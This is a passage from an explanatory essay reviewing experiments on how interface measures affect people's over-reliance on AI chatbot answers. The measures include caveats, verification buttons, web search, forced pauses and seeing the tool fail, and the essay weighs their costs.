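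This is the most direct comparison between warning people and changing the task, and changing the task worked better. But the people who chose to click may already have been more sceptical, so the group that had to click is a better test of the button. The experiment also can't show whether the button helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, because every answer was wrong. Each person had only one exchange with the assistant, so nobody had reason to think that checking was a waste of time.

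The investor can already check by opening another tab. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button beside their chatbot, and people still accepted many of its wrong answers. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one ordinary website for every question, and 63 never visited any.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of checking. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit a website, but more likely to send the chatbot another message. One participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". People also checked websites more when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Knowing more about AI terms did not predict checking, but it did predict more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong.

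The link between trust and checking could arise partly because checking changed people's trust. Yazan and colleagues treat trust as something people brought to the experiment, but they measured it at the end. By then, someone who had checked six answers and found three wrong would have good reason to report less trust.

About half the participants (104) used chatbots every day, so this study represents experienced users better than most do. But the chatbot in the experiment was new to them, and it was wrong half the time on questions the researchers had chosen to be difficult. Someone who rarely checks her own chatbot might check an unfamiliar one, so the study may overstate how careful experienced users are.

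The health assistant's button did the checking for her, whereas a search button leaves most of the work to the user, and that difference may matter a great deal. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Links to sources help for the same reason, when people open them.

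### Making people stop and think

Designers can also interrupt a user before she accepts an answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and planned pauses are meant to stop people from acting on their first thought. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues reported that forcing measures reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. But the measures that worked best were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, as Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues point out in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

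One such measure makes people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, so that they have something to compare it with. Later experiments suggest that this is weak protection by itself. Srinivasan and Thomason's participants always answered first, but without further help they still accepted 56.4% of the language model's wrong answers when their trust was high. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment had also answered first and were nearly certain they were right, yet the chatbot persuaded many of them to change their answers.

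A forced pause may also help. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a version in which people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before submitting their own. The pause gave them no new information, but they made better decisions and relied inappropriately on the AI less often. When people's trust was low, a ten-second message saying the AI was thinking did not help. Only the science questions included these pauses, so it is unknown whether a pause would help doctors.

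Ghosh and colleagues tested more demanding interruptions on 214 people over about an hour. An AI drew up a plan for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app, and then wrote a draft from it. The researchers had planted a mistake in three of the plans. Participants judged how ready the work was, responded to a prompt about the plan, and judged the work again. One group had to say what the AI had assumed when it chose a particular step, and another what would happen if the most important step failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

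The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. People thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, so a company that asked its customers which version they liked could choose the less effective one.

Forcing measures do not always work. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three forcing measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, especially among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. This is a serious limitation because these people may need the most help. Jones and colleagues likewise found that people who enjoy thinking hard were best at resisting a chatbot's arguments.

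The investor would probably gain little from pausing before she accepts the savings limit. She has no other figure in mind, and ten seconds of thought will not give her one. Pausing could help if she remembered that limits change every year or used the time to look up the number.

### Seeing the tool fail

Seeing an AI tool fail might persuade someone who discounts a description of the failure. *Learning to Prompt in the Classroom to Understand AI Limits* (Ognibene, Theophilou and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot lesson for 30 high-school students. After a talk about AI, the students tried to get ChatGPT to produce a natural educational conversation and found it difficult. They then learned some prompting techniques and tried again, with better results. Surveys before and after the lesson suggested that the students now understood ChatGPT's limits better, including its unreliability, and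 felt more positive about AI.

The students learned about the tool's faults without turning against it, which is encouraging. But the study recorded only attitudes and knowledge, had no comparison group, and did not follow up with the students. They could also see the failure for themselves and fix it with a better prompt. A student could reasonably conclude that bad answers come from bad questions, which would not protect the investor, because her question was clear.

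Earlier research suggests that people can overreact to a visible error. Nourani and colleagues cite Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who found in 2015 that people tended to avoid an algorithm and prefer a human after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. The 2015 paper's title says that people do this "erroneously", because an algorithm that errs may still be the better adviser.

People were more forgiving of chatbots in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. In the first, all 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the last conversation, about a question they had been unsure of, the chatbot argued for the right answer with some students and the wrong answer with others. The percentages below are calculated from the published totals, and the last row is approximate because of rounding.

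| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 94% | 96% |
| Right twice | 87% | 71% |
| Wrong every time | about 50% | about 75% |

Students who knew the chatbot had made two errors accepted nearly as much right advice as students whose chatbot had never erred, and less wrong advice, although this apparent gain in judgement could easily be chance. After four known errors, students rejected more advice of both kinds, and seem to have rejected right advice more often than wrong. The percentages behind these comparisons each come from only about 15 to 25 people, but changes in students' confidence support part of the pattern. Arguing for the right answer helped the chatbot shift students' confidence more if it had been right twice than if it had always been wrong (*p* = 0.02).

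A long run of failures may therefore make people rely on the tool too little without teaching them which answers to doubt. Showing a few errors among good answers would be safer and would represent a modern chatbot more accurately. Users also need to find out which answers were wrong, and novices usually can't do that alone. A regulator such as the FCA could help by showing real chatbot answers about savings next to the correct figures, but researchers haven't yet tested this on regular chatbot users.

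### What the measures cost, and how long they last

Some measures require much more of the user than others. The table also shows how little experience people had with the particular tool in each experiment.

| Measure | Warns or changes the task | Experience with the tool | Cost to the user | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caveat at high trust | Warns | 15 to 20 minutes | A few sentences to read, and a trust rating after each answer | Behaviour |
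| Warning icon | Warns | One exchange | Almost nothing | Opinion |
| Button that checks the answer | Changes the task | One exchange | A click and a result to read | Opinion |
| Web search beside the chatbot | Changes the task | Six questions | Time to find and compare pages | Behaviour |
| Ten-second pause | Changes the task | About 15 minutes | Ten seconds an answer | Behaviour |
| Question about the AI's assumptions | Changes the task | About an hour | At least one question per draft | Judgements of the AI's work |

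None of these experiments retested people on a later day, so they cannot show whether the caution lasts. There are reasons to expect it to fade. Caveats worked less well when they came with every answer. Users could also learn to click a verification button without paying attention, as people did with the app store's permission lists, especially if the button nearly always confirmed the answer. Even a frightening failure may not change a user for good, since a severe collision did not permanently change the young drivers.

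A measure that takes very little time can be worthwhile even if it works only occasionally. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and a ten-second pause stops the investor from accepting one in ten of the wrong answers she would otherwise accept. Pausing at every answer then saves time overall if a mistake would waste more than about 83 minutes. For the three-minute check in the earlier example, the threshold was just over three hours.

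The pause would be much more worthwhile if it appeared only with answers that quote a tax limit. If 12 in 50 of those answers were wrong, as in an earlier example, the pause would save time overall when a mistake would waste more than about seven minutes. It could include a link to the official figure, which the investor could check during the ten seconds. She might also keep noticing the pause, because she would see it only a few times a year.
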